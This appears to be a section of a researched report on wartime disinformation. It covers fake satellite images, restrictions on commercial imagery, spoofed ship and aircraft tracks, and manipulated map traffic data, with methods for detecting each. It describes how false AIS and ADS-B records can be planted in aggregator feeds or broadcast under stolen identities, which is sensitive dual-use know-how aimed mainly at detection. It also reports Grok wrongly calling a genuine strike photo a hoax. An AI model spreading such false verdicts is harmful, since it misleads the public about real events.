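The volume of fakes also made people reject real images. After the strike on the school in Minab, some users accused news outlets of publishing an old picture from Kabul. The picture was genuine, but Grok's replies supported the accusation and for hours called the reports a hoax, according to Eurovision News Spotlight's *AI on the frontlines*. Mahsa Alimardani of the human rights group WITNESS says in the Reuters Institute's *Trolling, memes and deepfakes* (2026) that opposition media and diaspora accounts dismissed verified pictures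 of the victims because the lighting was "too good" or the scene resembled a performance.

### Limits on satellite images

When images circulated that supposedly showed a fire at Niamey airport in Niger, the satellite company Vantor, formerly Maxar, used its own pictures to confirm that the images were fake. This check requires a recent image of the location, and such images became scarce during the 2026 war.

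Planet Labs runs more than 200 satellites, which can photograph most of the Earth's land once a day. CJR's *Blind Spots* (2026) traces how the company restricted access to these images. On 6 March it began delaying new images of the Gulf states, Iraq and nearby conflict zones by four days. On 11 March it extended the delay to 14 days and added all of Iran. On 4 April it made the delay indefinite and applied it to images dating back to 8 March, with exceptions for urgent needs or the public interest.

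Planet said it wanted to stop adversaries from using its pictures to target allied and NATO-partner personnel and civilians. In March, Planet and Vantor told the *Washington Post* that they were not acting on government orders. Shakil (2026) reports that by April Planet was complying with a US government request to all satellite imagery providers. Vantor still said that it had received no explicit request and was applying its own long-standing policies, which allow it to tighten access in wartime.

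Delaying the release of imagery has a plausible military purpose, because a picture of parked aircraft helps someone who wants to hit them that day. The argument for withholding it indefinitely is weaker. Sam Lair of the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies told CJR that a two-week delay would solve the targeting problem, and guessed that the more likely motive was embarrassment over what the images revealed. CJR found no evidence that Iran had used pictures from any American vendor, and noted reports that Iran obtained imagery from China. Kevin O'Connell, a former head of the US Office of Space Commerce, said in Militarnyi's *U.S. Pressures Satellite Companies to Restrict Access to Middle East Imagery* (2026) that Chinese and other competitors quickly offered pictures of the same places.

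The open-source investigator Benjamin Strick told CJR that the blackout removed independent checks in the first 24 to 72 hours after a strike, when the parties still dispute what happened. During that period, there might be no genuine image to compare with an edited picture of a base. Armed forces have their own satellites and can buy access that the public can't, so the limits probably hurt them less directly. But the limits also affect outside investigators, whose published corrections reach automated tools, as Grok's use of the community note shows.

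*Washington Post* reporters worked around the gap by using satellite images Iran had released of more than a hundred strikes on sites belonging to the US and its partners. They laid these over the latest high-resolution Planet images they could get and over lower-resolution European ones, and concluded that the Iranian images appeared genuine. They also searched older Planet images and found ten damaged or destroyed structures that Iran's images did not include. In total they counted 217 such structures and 11 pieces of equipment at 15 American military sites. An interested party can evidently supply accurate images, but Evan Hill, one of the reporters, said that recent Planet images would have made them fully confident.

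In early July, Planet restored access to about 250,000 images taken since 9 March, according to *250 000 снимков показывают масштабы разрушений в Иране* (Кенер, 2026). The images document damage at nearly 800 Iranian military sites. They help with a later count of the damage, but were released months too late to check a claim made in April. By November, Planet had restored access only in part.

### Google Earth's image generator

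On 30 July 2026 Google added an AI image generator to Google Earth, which investigators use to find the originals of edited pictures. The announcement, *Transform any place with Nano Banana in Google Earth* (Horowitz, 2026), invited users to zoom in on a place and type what they wanted to see. Its examples included Pompeii before the eruption and a shopping district on an empty lot in Tokyo.

Researchers tried more harmful requests within hours. Henk van Ess asked for images of refugees at the Mexican border, a nuclear plant in Iran and a bomb crater at a hospital in Gaza, and told NPR that the tool refused nothing. NPR's reporters made a picture of Iran's Kharg Island on fire. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Google Introduces Deepfake Satellite Imagery* (2026), Matt Korda describes placing a fake Russian missile silo beside a real one. Van Ess objected mainly that the fakes now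 came from the same tool people use to check whether pictures are real.

Google first replied that it blocked harmful topics and that every generated image carried an invisible watermark its other products could detect. Korda answered that researchers had quickly disproved the watermark claim, and that a casual viewer would never run the check anyway. The next day Google withdrew the feature while it worked on stronger safeguards, saying that some users had shared screenshots that appeared to break its rules. According to Axios' *Google yanks satellite image editor after deepfake outcry* (2026), Google also stressed that generated images had never appeared to others in the main Google Earth view.

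That last point means the feature did not corrupt the archive that exposed the Tehran Times fake. The kind of forgery it enables already existed, since someone had apparently combined Google Earth images with Google's AI to make the Bahrain picture months earlier. The feature reduced the effort to one click, and Godin expected such fakes to proliferate as a result.

### Automated damage assessment

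After a strike, a commander needs to know whether the target still works. Damage-assessment software estimates this by comparing images from before and after. It aligns them so that each building occupies the same pixels in both, then finds the building outlines in the "before" image and checks for changes inside them. Many such models are trained on xBD, a public collection of paired images of disaster sites in which people have graded each building on a four-step scale from undamaged to destroyed.

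This comparison assumes that both pictures are authentic, so the software treats rubble edited into the "after" image as real damage. If the forgery is made from the archived "before" image, the false damage is even easier for the software to pick out, because the two pictures line up perfectly and almost nothing else differs. A genuine pair taken a year apart would show different shadows, vehicles and vegetation. Software could therefore flag pairs that match too well outside the supposed damage, which would automate the observation about the parked cars. A forger could also erase real damage, so that a successful strike looks like a miss and the attacker wastes another missile.

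Methods that use many images are harder to fool with one. In 2024 the researcher Ollie Ballinger published a method based on free radar images from the European satellite Sentinel-1. It compares the average radar brightness of each spot before and after an event, relative to how much that brightness normally varies:

t = (m₂ − m₁) / √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂)

Here m₁ and m₂ are the average brightness before and after, s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of images. The further t is from zero, the more likely that something changed. Suppose a roof averages −8 decibels in 12 earlier images and −11 in four later ones, with a standard deviation of 1 in both periods. Then t is about −5.2, a strong sign of damage. If one of the later images is false and shows −11, while the other three still show −8, t is only about −0.9, which is unremarkable.

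Given one damaged and one undamaged building, Ballinger's method ranked the damaged one higher 88% of the time in Ukraine and 81% in Gaza. This radar is too coarse to show much about a small target such as a single antenna, and the later average takes several passes to build up. High-resolution photographs show the finer detail. Abdel-Ghani (2026), in *US blocks satellite imagery to conceal the impact of its strikes*, describes a monitoring tool for Gaza that has combined radar and photographs since 2023, and reports that the limits on American images make it harder to identify what kind of building a strike destroyed and which weapon hit it.

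### Detectors of synthetic satellite images

Software can also look for traces that an image generator leaves in the pixels. In an early demonstration, *Deep fake geography?* (2021), Bo Zhao and colleagues used a generative network to redraw a neighbourhood of Tacoma, Washington, in the visual style of Seattle or Beijing. They then trained a classifier to separate the fakes from real images by 26 features of colour, texture and frequency. The study showed that satellite images could be faked this way and that software could detect some of the fakes. Its results are weak evidence about current fakes, because newer generators work differently and leave different traces.

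*RSFAKE-1M* (2025) tested detectors on fakes from diffusion models, a newer type of generator that builds a picture by gradually removing noise. Its dataset contains half a million real overhead images and half a million fakes from ten such models. Existing detectors performed poorly on the fakes, but training on the dataset made them noticeably better at detecting unfamiliar ones.

Detectors can lose a great deal of accuracy on images from an unfamiliar generator. In *GenImage* (2023), a benchmark of ordinary photographs, a standard network trained on pictures from Stable Diffusion classified 99.9% of images correctly when the fakes came from the same generator. Its accuracy fell to 52% on fakes from an older generator, BigGAN, where guessing would give 50%. These figures may not carry over to satellite images or newer detectors, but an analyst seldom knows which generator a forger used,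 so a high score on familiar fakes is a poor guide to how well a detector will work in a war.

Edited images are also hard to detect because most of the picture is genuine and only a small patch carries any trace of a generator. The detector ImageWhisperer rated a fake image of burning Qatari oil fields as likely AI-generated with 73% confidence. DW had firmer evidence from the visible Gemini watermark in the corner.

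### Who received the fakes

Most of the documented fakes were posted publicly to influence opinion, and their makers wanted views, money or a better story about the war. Published investigations found that they reached social media users and newsrooms, but none reports that one entered a military system. Korda, who considers the Google Earth feature dangerous, writes that such images are unlikely on their own to start wars or influence targeting. One reason is probably that military systems receiving pictures directly from a satellite operator don't need to collect them from X.

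Public silence is weak evidence, however, because an armed force that had fallen for a fake would have good reason to keep it secret. Fakes can also get through professional supply chains. *Der Spiegel* removed from its Iran coverage several pictures that were very likely AI-generated. The Decoder reports that they came from the agency SalamPix and passed through the French agency Abaca Press into German image databases, which also supplied other newsrooms. An Iranian photographer admitted feeding in pictures from a Revolutionary Guards platform without labelling them. The newsrooms normally trusted the supplier that sent them the pictures, and an intelligence agency that buys commercial images depends on its suppliers in much the same way.

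## False ship and aircraft tracks

Analysts often check pictures and posts against AIS and ADS-B, the position broadcasts of ships and aircraft. A claim that a tanker is burning off a port is easier to believe if the tanker's track ends there. But engineers designed these broadcasts to prevent collisions and assumed that senders would be honest.

### What the messages contain

The Automatic Identification System (AIS) was developed in the 1990s, after the oil tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground. It is now compulsory for passenger ships and for ships of 300 gross tons or more on international voyages. A ship under way reports its position, speed, course, heading and the transmitter's nine-digit number (MMSI) every two to ten seconds. Every six minutes it also sends its name, call sign, dimensions, destination and IMO number, which stays with the ship for its working life. Other ships can receive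 these messages from 20 to 30 nautical miles away, and satellites can also receive them.

ADS-B works in much the same way. An aircraft finds its position by satellite navigation and broadcasts it with its call sign and a unique 24-bit address.

According to Kessler and Zorri's *AIS Spoofing*, an AIS receiver can't check whether a reported position is valid, exactly when it was sent, who sent it, or whether someone altered the message. An ADS-B receiver can't verify the sender either. The designers of AIS had good reason to leave out encryption, since ships of every flag must be able to read each other's messages. Digital signatures would have kept the messages readable, but security was not a priority when they designed it.

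Few analysts receive the radio signals themselves. Services such as MarineTraffic and Flightradar24 gather messages from shore stations, satellites and volunteers' receivers, merge them and pass them on. Someone can therefore plant a false track in the merged data without transmitting a radio signal.

### Four causes of a false track

A crew can falsify the position its ship reports through the Automatic Identification System (AIS). *She Spoofed Sea Ships by the Sea Shore* (Raymaker, Von Brock et al., 2026) describes the *Hyperion*, a sanctioned tanker that appeared to be on land near Vladivostok while it was collecting Russian oil. Other ships in the same waters showed nothing unusual, so the false position came from the *Hyperion* itself. A crew could also switch AIS off, but insurers and ports treat gaps in the record as a warning sign. A false position keeps the record continuous and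 only has to deceive people who are too far away to see the ship.

An impostor can broadcast a radio message in the name of a real ship or one that doesn't exist. On a nearby ship's electronic chart, the false vessel looks the same as a real one. Warships are easy to impersonate because they are exempt from the duty to broadcast and are often silent, so there is often no genuine signal that conflicts with the false one.

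GNSS interference can falsify the reported positions of many ships and aircraft at once. In Scientific American's *Why ships in the Strait of Hormuz can’t trust their navigation screens*, the engineer Todd Humphreys explains that a spoofer imitates a whole set of navigation satellites from a single antenna. Receivers in range then compute a false position, and each ship's AIS broadcasts that position even though nobody aboard has tampered with anything. In May 2025 the container ship *MSC Antonia* ran aground in the Red Sea after GNSS interference and stayed there for more than five weeks.

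Finally, someone can insert false records directly into an online aggregator. In late January 2026, a flight-tracking map appeared to show the US president's aircraft drawing a cartoon of Vice President J.D. Vance over Mar-a-Lago, a prank recorded in Know Your Meme's *Air Force One J.D. Vance Meme Spoof*. According to Supercar Blondie's *A fake Air Force One seemed to appear over the United States*, the prankster probably fed made-up data into the network through a ground receiver. Pilots and air traffic controllers would not have seen the fake track, because no aircraft had sent the messages.

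All four causes can produce the same line on a map. To tell them apart, an analyst needs to know whether a craft was really there, whether nearby craft had the same problem, and which receivers picked up the signal.

### The warships of 2020 and 2021

The founding study of planted tracks began when an analyst at Global Fishing Watch, a nonprofit that monitors activity at sea, noticed yachts hundreds of miles out in the Atlantic whose signals had supposedly reached antennas on shore. Such antennas rarely receive anything from more than about 60 miles away. The yachts were part of simulated races, whose organizers had fed the invented positions into a public AIS site. From there, the positions could pass to other data providers.

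Global Fishing Watch's *Systematic Data Analysis Reveals False Vessel Tracks* (2021) then examined a more serious case. A Swedish newspaper had reported that nine Swedish Navy vessels appeared to be on manoeuvres on 4 and 5 February 2021, and the navy confirmed that the positions were false. The tracks looked plausible on a map, but in AIS message fields that the map doesn't display, the analyst found a pattern that distinguished the false positions from genuine ones.

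A search for the same pattern in the global database found nearly 100 naval vessels, mostly American and European, with suspect tracks between August 2020 and July 2021. The analyst compared some of these tracks with free satellite images from Sentinel-1, whose synthetic aperture radar (SAR) works at night and through cloud, and Sentinel-2, which takes optical images. The images confirmed false positions for 15 vessels from seven countries. When the pattern was present, none of the available images showed a ship at the broadcast position, but when the same vessels broadcast normal tracks, every available image did.

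That second comparison makes the result much stronger because it rules out the possibility that the satellites couldn't detect these ships. One suspect track placed the 100-metre American survey vessel *Bruce C. Heezen* in the North Sea on 18 September 2020. The radar image showed nothing there, although it clearly showed two fishing trawlers nearby, 35 and 27 metres long. Other false tracks placed the British aircraft carrier *Queen Elizabeth* and five other warships about 20 miles off Ireland. Most of the nearly 100 vessels had no image from the right moment, so their tracks are still only suspected to be false.

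Only shore stations, not satellites, had received the suspect positions, which suggests that someone inserted the records into the data without a radio broadcast. One position near Kiel, Germany, came from a receiver more than 300 miles away in Gdynia, Poland. But other false positions came from nearby receivers, and several stations were involved, so Global Fishing Watch could not establish how the records entered the data or who made them.

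Some of the tracks would have been provocative if true. Eleven warships from NATO and allied countries seemed to enter Russian waters near Kaliningrad and Murmansk or the disputed waters around Crimea, and two Russian warships seemed to enter Ukrainian and Polish waters. On 18 and 19 June 2021, the British destroyer HMS *Defender* and the Dutch frigate *Evertsen* appeared to sail from Odessa to the Russian naval base at Sevastopol, but witnesses and a live webcam showed that both were still docked in Odessa.

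Four days later the *Defender* did sail past Crimea, going about 1.8 nautical miles into the disputed waters. Russia said it fired warning shots and dropped bombs in the ship's path. The destroyer was broadcasting AIS, which created a public record of its true course. There is no evidence that the earlier false track influenced Russia's response. A similar track during the real passage would have been much harder to refute, because there was no webcam at sea to show the ship's actual position.

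### The tanker *Skipper* and the Strait of Hormuz

In more recent cases, one cause of a false track has quickly followed another. The US Coast Guard boarded the sanctioned oil tanker *Skipper* on 10 December 2025. SkyTruth's *Analysis Shows Intercepted Oil Tanker Demonstrated Spoofing Activity* describes three false episodes in the ship's track that year. On 5 July, outside interference made the ship appear to circle at an Iranian oil terminal for about half an hour. A few hours later, the crew very likely began falsifying its position, and the ship appeared to sail towards Iraqi waters. A radar image from the next morning showed nothing at the broadcast position, where a 333-metre tanker would have been obvious. The tracking company TankerTrackers found the ship at Iran's Kharg Island on 8 July.

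From 27 October to 8 December the *Skipper* appeared to drift off Guyana, but an image published by the *New York Times* showed it at a Venezuelan oil terminal on 18 November. A program that labelled the whole record "GNSS interference" because of that half hour in July would have mislabelled more than six weeks of what was probably deliberate deception.

During the 2026 war with Iran, interference with satellite navigation became severe around the Strait of Hormuz. *Electronic Fog of War* (Schuler, 2026) reports that the Joint Maritime Information Center, a naval information service for merchant ships, counted more than 600 disruptions there in 24 hours. On 10 March, ships off the United Arab Emirates seemed to sail in straight lines towards the strait. MarineTraffic judged these movements false because they didn't match the ships' reported headings, which normally come from a compass and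 aren't affected by false satellite signals. The analytics firm Kpler began filtering out false crossings and port calls, which could otherwise have entered oil-market data as real trade.

On 11 May about 120 ships appeared in a circle an hour's drive inland from Abu Dhabi, supposedly travelling at nearly 50 knots. An analyst quoted in Insurance Journal's *Ships’ Signals Go Haywire as Hormuz Strait Tensions Escalate* (2026) thought Gulf states had probably switched on electronic defences after Iranian attacks. Humphreys, speaking about the first two weeks of the war, was "quite certain" that Iran was responsible. Both may be right about different periods. A false track is poor evidence that someone wanted to deceive intelligence analysts, because the interference may have been meant for drones or missiles.

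Other false signals had no obvious military use. Seatrade Maritime News' *The rise of AIS ‘trolling’ in the Strait of Hormuz* describes vessels with names such as *Jersey Devil 404* and *Dead Wallet Crew*. Some seemed to be real ships broadcasting a false name or destination, while others matched no known ship. Nobody had identified the people responsible. Arsenio Longo, founder of the maritime intelligence platform Huax, said that no sailor would take such names seriously, but that somebody still had to check each one.

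A more plausible ship appeared around 21 November, four months after the United States reimposed a naval blockade on Iran. Its signal identified it as the *Khat Shekan*, or "Line Breaker", a loaded Iranian supertanker bound for China. TankerTrackers soon declared it nonexistent, and Euronews' *Tracker says Iranian tanker reported in Strait of Hormuz is fake* (2026) reported a tracker's verdict on the 22nd. The signal kept moving, and by the 23rd it had apparently passed the American warships.

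Identity checks exposed the fake Iranian tanker at Hormuz. gCaptain's *Fake Iran Tanker Highlights Uncertainty Around Hormuz Traffic* (2026), a Bloomberg story, reports that the ship had no IMO number or earlier voyages and was missing from several other tracking platforms. FleetLeaks' *Spoofed AIS Tanker Signal Poses as Iranian Ship at Hormuz* (2026), citing other outlets, adds that satellite images showed no vessel making the reported movements. Analysts suggested that Tehran might be sending a message, though nobody has shown who sent the signal. A stolen identity would have taken longer to check. Before the war, tankers carrying Iranian oil sometimes used the identities of demolished ships, which have IMO numbers and past voyages.

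Missing ships distort tracking data at least as much as invented ones. In its advisory of 12 November, JMIC (2026) reported that independent tracking showed between a few and just over ten ships a day crossing the strait, while US naval data showed an average of about 34 American-assisted crossings. An automated count based on AIS would therefore have missed more than half the traffic. Outsiders can't easily check the American figure, but captains were switching off their transponders to avoid attack, which would explain a gap of this kind. This hid the ships mainly from the public, since radar and satellites can still detect a ship without AIS, as Sharma (2026) points out in *Dark Transits in Hormuz*.

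### Finding impossible motion

Ships are heavy and change speed slowly, so software can predict where one should be a few minutes from now. Raymaker and colleagues, at the Georgia Institute of Technology, used this to search for GNSS spoofing worldwide. Their method assumes that a ship keeps its speed and direction between reports:

predicted position = last estimated position + estimated velocity × elapsed time

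A Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking moving objects, compares each prediction with the new report and updates its estimate of position and velocity, giving more weight to whichever has the lower expected error. The software flags a report that is more than 5 kilometres from the prediction, implies a speed above 60 knots, or gives a position on land.

A ship heading east at 12 knots, or about 22 kilometres an hour, should be 1.1 kilometres further east after three minutes. If its next report puts it 40 kilometres to the north, the error is about 40 kilometres and the implied speed is over 400 knots, so the report breaks two of the three rules. The ships shown inland near Abu Dhabi would have passed the speed rule at 50 knots but failed the rule about land.

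Single errors are common, so the method records an episode only when at least 70% of a ship's reports in a 30-minute window are suspect. For each episode, it then draws a line from the ship's last normal position to its first normal one afterwards, and groups the places where lines from different ships cross. It excludes ships whose episodes never overlap with another ship's, because a faulty transmitter or a dishonest crew could explain those episodes.

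The researchers applied this method to more than 367,000 vessels between late November 2024 and early February 2025. They found 17,936 episodes on 2,663 vessels, and 31 persistent hotspots. They judge the evidence of spoofing to be strong at 22 or more of the hotspots. Of these, 13 match outside reports of interference, and nine show distinctive shared patterns that nobody had reported before. The evidence for the other nine hotspots is only suggestive. In the Red Sea, ships' reported positions jumped in January 2025 onto the same false line that the *MSC Antonia* followed in May. Hormuz was already a hotspot more than a year before the 2026 war.

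The evidence for the 13 is stronger than for the nine new ones, because the researchers graded the patterns themselves and had no true ship positions to compare against at this scale. But other checks support the method. In 22 busy ports without reported spoofing, it flagged a median of less than 0.1% of vessels. The typical hotspot involved ships from 30 flag states, and ships from so many states are very unlikely to have falsified their positions together.

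This method would not have caught the *Khat Shekan*. The ship's reported movements were smooth and stayed at sea, so the method would probably not have flagged them, and even a wild jump would have affected only one ship. The researchers deliberately excluded single-ship anomalies because AIS data can't show whether one strange track comes from an invented ship, a lying crew or a broken transmitter. The 5-kilometre limit also hides small displacements that can matter. HMS *Defender* was only about 3.3 kilometres inside the disputed waters off Crimea, so a false shift of that size could make a warship seem to be on the other side of the line.

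*SeaSpoofFinder* (Winkel, Willems and colleagues, 2026) similarly flags possible spoofing only when at least two ships jump from the same area to almost exactly the same spot. The tool found recurring patterns near Kaliningrad, in the Black Sea and off Haifa, and a single case among boats that were probably on the Moscow River. It also raised apparent false alarms around Amsterdam almost every day. *AIS-Based Maritime GNSS RFI Monitoring With Multi-Vessel Coherence and Communication-Integrity Artifact Mitigation* (Park, Cho and Son, 2026) traces some false alarms to two ships using the same MMSI, because software joins their positions into one track that leaps back and forth between them. After removing such errors from about 966 million messages from Korean waters, the researchers were left with 48 events consistent with spoofing and 98 consistent with jamming, which blocks the satellite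 signal and leaves gaps in the reports.

Winkel and colleagues wanted a feed with as little filtering as possible, because some providers delete implausible positions before passing the data on. An intelligence agency that buys a filtered feed will see fewer implausible tracks, but may also lose the evidence that someone was interfering with navigation.

### Checking tracks against radar images and radio signals

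To test a plausible track, an analyst needs a sensor that doesn't depend on what the ship reports, such as SAR. Software uses the AIS reports to estimate where the ship should have been when the image was taken, then looks for a bright return there. If there is none, the track is probably false, provided that the ship is large enough to detect and the sea was not too rough. Sentinel-1 reliably detects vessels over 50 metres long. If the image shows a ship that matches no track, that ship has either switched off its AIS or is reporting a position somewhere else.

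A satellite image showing a ship at the reported position is weaker evidence that a track is real than an image showing no ship is that the track is false, because in a crowded strait another tanker may be near the false position. There may also be no image from the right time. The American destroyer *Roosevelt* supposedly went four nautical miles into Russian waters near Kaliningrad in November 2020, but the track was so short that no satellite image coincided with it. Even over Europe, Sentinel-1 imaged a given place only about every other day at the time of the 2021 study.

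Some commercial satellites instead detect the radio signals that ships give off, including those from their radars. They can locate a source to within about a kilometre in good conditions, but can't tell which ship it is. Software therefore has to match each detection to an AIS track. Grimm, Jongman and colleagues (2026), in *Pairing AIS with RF*, compared two ways of doing this in November 2026. One was a pair hidden Markov model, a statistical method that compares a detection with a ship's whole track and allows for noise and gaps. The other simply chose the nearest track, counting both distance and time:

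score = distance / 6 km + time difference / 3 hours

The software selects the ship with the lowest score. If one ship passed 1 kilometre from the detected signal, five minutes before or after the detection, it scores 0.17 for distance plus 0.03 for time, or 0.20. If another passed half a kilometre away but two hours before the detection, it scores 0.08 plus 0.67, or 0.75. The software selects the first ship, whereas a rule that used distance alone would select the second.

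When a detection had several possible matches, the simple method was right 90.1% of the time, compared with 85.8% for the best version of the hidden Markov model. Matching by distance alone was right 63.3% of the time, and random choice would have been right 41.4%. The simple method was also better at recognising detections from ships that had no AIS track.

These figures come from simulated detections, because real satellite data were not publicly available. The researchers took genuine AIS tracks of American coastal cargo traffic, removed those with implausible motion, and added random position errors averaging about a kilometre. They included no missed detections or false alarms. The result is a good reason to try the simple method before a complicated one, but it doesn't show how often either would expose a false track at sea. There, a missing radio detection might mean that no ship was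 present or only that the satellite failed to detect it.

### False aircraft

Multilateration provides a check on aircraft tracks that is seldom available at sea. It calculates a transmitter's location from the times its signal reaches different receivers, regardless of the position given in the message.

Suppose receivers A and B are 60 kilometres apart, and a message gives an aircraft's position as halfway between them. If the position were true, the message would reach both receivers at the same moment, but it reaches A 100 microseconds earlier. Radio waves travel about 300 metres in a microsecond, so the sender must be 30 kilometres closer to A than to B, and the reported position is false. The sender could be anywhere on a curve of points that fit this difference. If it is on the straight line between the receivers, it is 15 kilometres from A and 45 from B. A third receiver adds a second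 curve, and a fourth makes it possible to work out the altitude as well.

ADS-B Exchange, a public tracking site, needs four receivers and a suitable transponder to locate an aircraft by comparing when its signal reaches each receiver. The receivers' clocks must also agree closely, since an error of one microsecond changes the calculated difference in distance by 300 metres. Over the open ocean there are usually too few receivers. Near a city there may be dozens, and a false record inserted through one receiver's feed should stand out because the others did not detect the signal. But agreement between feeds is very weak evidence if one person controls several of them.

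Multilateration can detect a false position, but it can't detect a false identity broadcast from a true position. In February 2026 The Jerusalem Post carried a Reuters investigation of a large Chinese military drone that had flown at least 23 times since August 2025 while broadcasting the identifying addresses of other aircraft. It mostly appeared as an Ilyushin-62 cargo plane from Belarus, and once as a British Typhoon fighter before switching to three other identities within about 20 minutes. The drone was over the South China Sea, where its broadcasts placed it, so multilateration would have confirmed the track.

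The drone used the same call sign throughout, and an amateur tracker, Amelia Smith, linked that call sign to the Wing Loong 2. On 18 November, the real Ilyushin took off near Belarus while the drone was using the Ilyushin's address. Software can check for such conflicts automatically, since one aircraft can't be in two places at once. Diplomats and analysts told Reuters that the disguise was unlikely to fully fool air traffic controllers or military radar, but could waste time in a crisis. Some saw the flights as a rehearsal for Taiwan, but that is an interpretation of the routes and can't be established from the data.

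China has made similar accusations. In 2020 it said that American spy planes had used false civilian identities at least 100 times that year, according to Liu in the *South China Morning Post*.

An unknown identity can also belong to a real aircraft. *Mystery Flight From Rome to Tehran* (Cenciotti, 2026) describes a business jet that flew to Iran on 3 November 2026, stayed about eight hours and left. Its address came from Italy's allocation and its call sign resembled an Italian registration, but neither had appeared in public records. A database search would have flagged both this jet and the *Khat Shekan*, and deleting every unregistered craft would have removed a possibly sensitive flight along with the fake tanker.

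To find GNSS interference, public monitors look for signs like those they use for ships, such as aircraft that jump further than they could have flown or several aircraft that seem to be in the same place at once. There is less evidence on how well software can detect a single, carefully invented aircraft. *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for Advanced Air Mobility* (2026) recommends comparing ADS-B with multilateration and other sensors, but notes that no global standard exists for validating messages quickly enough for commercial avionics. Researchers often use ADS-B broadcasts as a reference for testing other software. *Stone Soup* (2025) treated ADS-B positions over Great Britain as ground truth in a test of aircraft tracking, but warned that someone could add false aircraft to such data.

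### Why the broadcasts still carry no signature

The usual proposal is for each transmitter to sign its messages digitally. It would use a secret key to compute a code for every message, which anyone with the matching public key could check. Receivers could then reject a message from someone who knew a ship's MMSI but lacked its key. If aggregators kept the codes, their customers could also detect most inserted records.

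The first obstacle to digitally signing position reports is the length of the signature. An AIS position report has 168 bits and an ADS-B message has 112, while a common type of digital signature needs 512. Signing every report would multiply the radio traffic on channels that are already busy near large ports. A ship could instead sign a batch of reports together, or attach a short code to each report and reveal the key for checking it a few seconds later. Both methods save space, but the receiver has to wait before it can trust a position, which is a drawback in a system for avoiding collisions.

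The change would also need worldwide agreement. Every flag state, including those that help their own tankers evade sanctions, would have to issue keys and cancel stolen ones. Old equipment would remain in use for years, and no captain could safely ignore an unsigned message, because it might come from a real ship ahead. An attacker could therefore keep sending unsigned messages until nearly everyone had changed over. Humphreys estimates that ships' satellite receivers are already perhaps 15 years out of date. He adds that crews may avoid using a better, improvised receiver because an insurer might refuse to pay after a collision if they had relied on unapproved equipment.

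Signatures would not stop a crew from falsifying its own ship's position, because the false report would still carry a valid signature. They also would not stop GNSS interference, because the transmitter would sign the wrong position calculated by its receiver. Countering that interference requires receivers that can recognise false satellite signals. Europe's Galileo satellites now authenticate their navigation data, but this helps only ships and aircraft whose receivers check the authentication.

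Intelligence agencies can improve their own data sooner by requiring suppliers to record which receiver picked up each message and when, instead of passing on only a name and a position. Global Fishing Watch lacked much of this information in 2021 and said it might have helped show where the false warship tracks came from.

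## Altered maps, traffic data and place reviews

Unlike ships, which must broadcast their positions by law, phones report theirs as a side effect of running a map app. Google and Waze, a navigation app that Google bought in 2013, match each phone to a road and estimate how fast the traffic there is moving. If phones on a fast road are moving slowly, the map colours the road red. Silicon UK's *Google Disables Ukraine Live Traffic Data* reports that Google uses the same anonymised location data from Android phones to estimate how busy shops and restaurants are.

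People also add information by hand. Waze users can report accidents, road closures and police cars, and edit roads and fuel prices. Google Maps users can add a business, correct its opening hours or review it. Checks on these contributions don't catch every false entry. The Map Room's *Can Places on Google Maps Be Trusted?* describes how the mapping specialist James Killick added a fake listing that appeared on the map within hours. In 2018 someone took over a New York florist's listing and marked the shop closed on Valentine's Day. Similar false entries could mislead an analyst who might use opening hours, or a review that complains about a checkpoint, to judge whether life in an occupied town is normal.

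### The traffic jam near Belgorod

At 3:15 a.m. on 24 February 2022, Google Maps showed a traffic jam on the road from the Russian city of Belgorod to the Ukrainian border. Jeffrey Lewis, an open-source researcher at the Middlebury Institute in California, tweeted that someone was on the move. *Google temporarily disables Google Maps live traffic data in Ukraine* (Culliford, 2022) reports that this was hours before Vladimir Putin announced the attack.

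Lewis gave the fullest account in Vice's *Google Maps Live Traffic Showed the Russian Invasion of Ukraine*. His team already had a radar image from the satellite company Capella Space that showed Russian armoured vehicles in columns. The traffic jam began where those vehicles had been, grew towards the border and disappeared there. Lewis thought the signal almost certainly came from the phones of civilians the army was keeping off the road, not from soldiers who had left their phones on, as many people assumed.

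The radar image made it possible to interpret the traffic jam. A crash or night-time roadworks could have produced the same red line on the map, and people forget the 3 a.m. jams that weren't followed by anything important.

By 27 February Google had stopped showing users anywhere in the world live traffic and how busy places were in Ukraine. It said this was for the safety of local communities, and that it had consulted regional authorities among others. *Google Maps, Waze disable live traffic data in Israel* (Morris, 2023) reports that Google hid live traffic in Israel on both apps in October 2023. In both countries, drivers still received directions based on current traffic. Google had therefore removed the overview that a distant observer would use, but it was still collecting traffic data, which false reports could still affect.

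### Pizza restaurants near the Pentagon

The idea that busy pizza restaurants near the Pentagon give warning of military action dates to at least the early 1990s, when a Domino's franchise owner in Washington told reporters that late-night orders had jumped before the Gulf War. An X account called Pentagon Pizza Report revived the idea using Google's data on how busy places are. The account became widely known on 12 June 2025, when it reported a surge in activity shortly before news broke of Israel's attack on Iran.

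The idea is plausible, since people who work late have to eat. But the franchise owner counted orders, whereas Google estimates how many people are in the restaurant. A large delivery to the Pentagon might add only the driver's phone to the data behind that estimate, while a ball game could add dozens of phones.

A made-up example shows why a few striking successes prove little. Suppose someone watches ten restaurants, each of which is unusually busy on 5% of evenings for ordinary, unrelated reasons. At least one will be unusually busy on 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40%, of evenings, about 146 a year. If four major military operations begin each year, and the restaurants have no connection with any of them, the chance that at least one operation follows a busy evening is still 1 − 0.6⁴, or 87%. Someone who posts only the successes will therefore have at least one to post in most years.

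Now suppose a surge occurs on 80% of evenings before an operation, twice the ordinary rate. A surge would raise the chance of an operation from 1.1% to only 2.2%, because operations are rare. The same surge would raise the estimate more for someone with other good reasons to expect an attack. If the chance was already 50%, it would rise to 67%. Lewis was in a similar position when he saw the jam near Belgorod.

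A simultaneous surge at several restaurants would be rarer and might be more informative, though a holiday or a big match could also fill them all. Testing this would require defining a surge in advance, recording every evening, and counting both the false alarms and the operations that no surge preceded. Screenshots of successes leave out these failures, so restaurant activity has no demonstrated predictive value. It would also be unreliable once an adversary knew analysts were watching it, because anyone can send people to a restaurant.

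### One person as many drivers

In 2020 the German artist Simon Weckert pulled a handcart of 99 second-hand phones through Berlin. According to *Google Maps Hacks*, an award page from the Japan Media Arts Festival, the cart could turn a green street red on Google Maps, which could make navigation apps reroute drivers. Weckert told Android Authority that each phone had its own Google account and SIM card. *A guy carted 99 phones around to create traffic jams* (2025), a repost of an older article, says the jam appeared only when the cart was moving and the street was empty. Google replied that it could tell cars from motorcycles in some regions but could not yet identify wagons.

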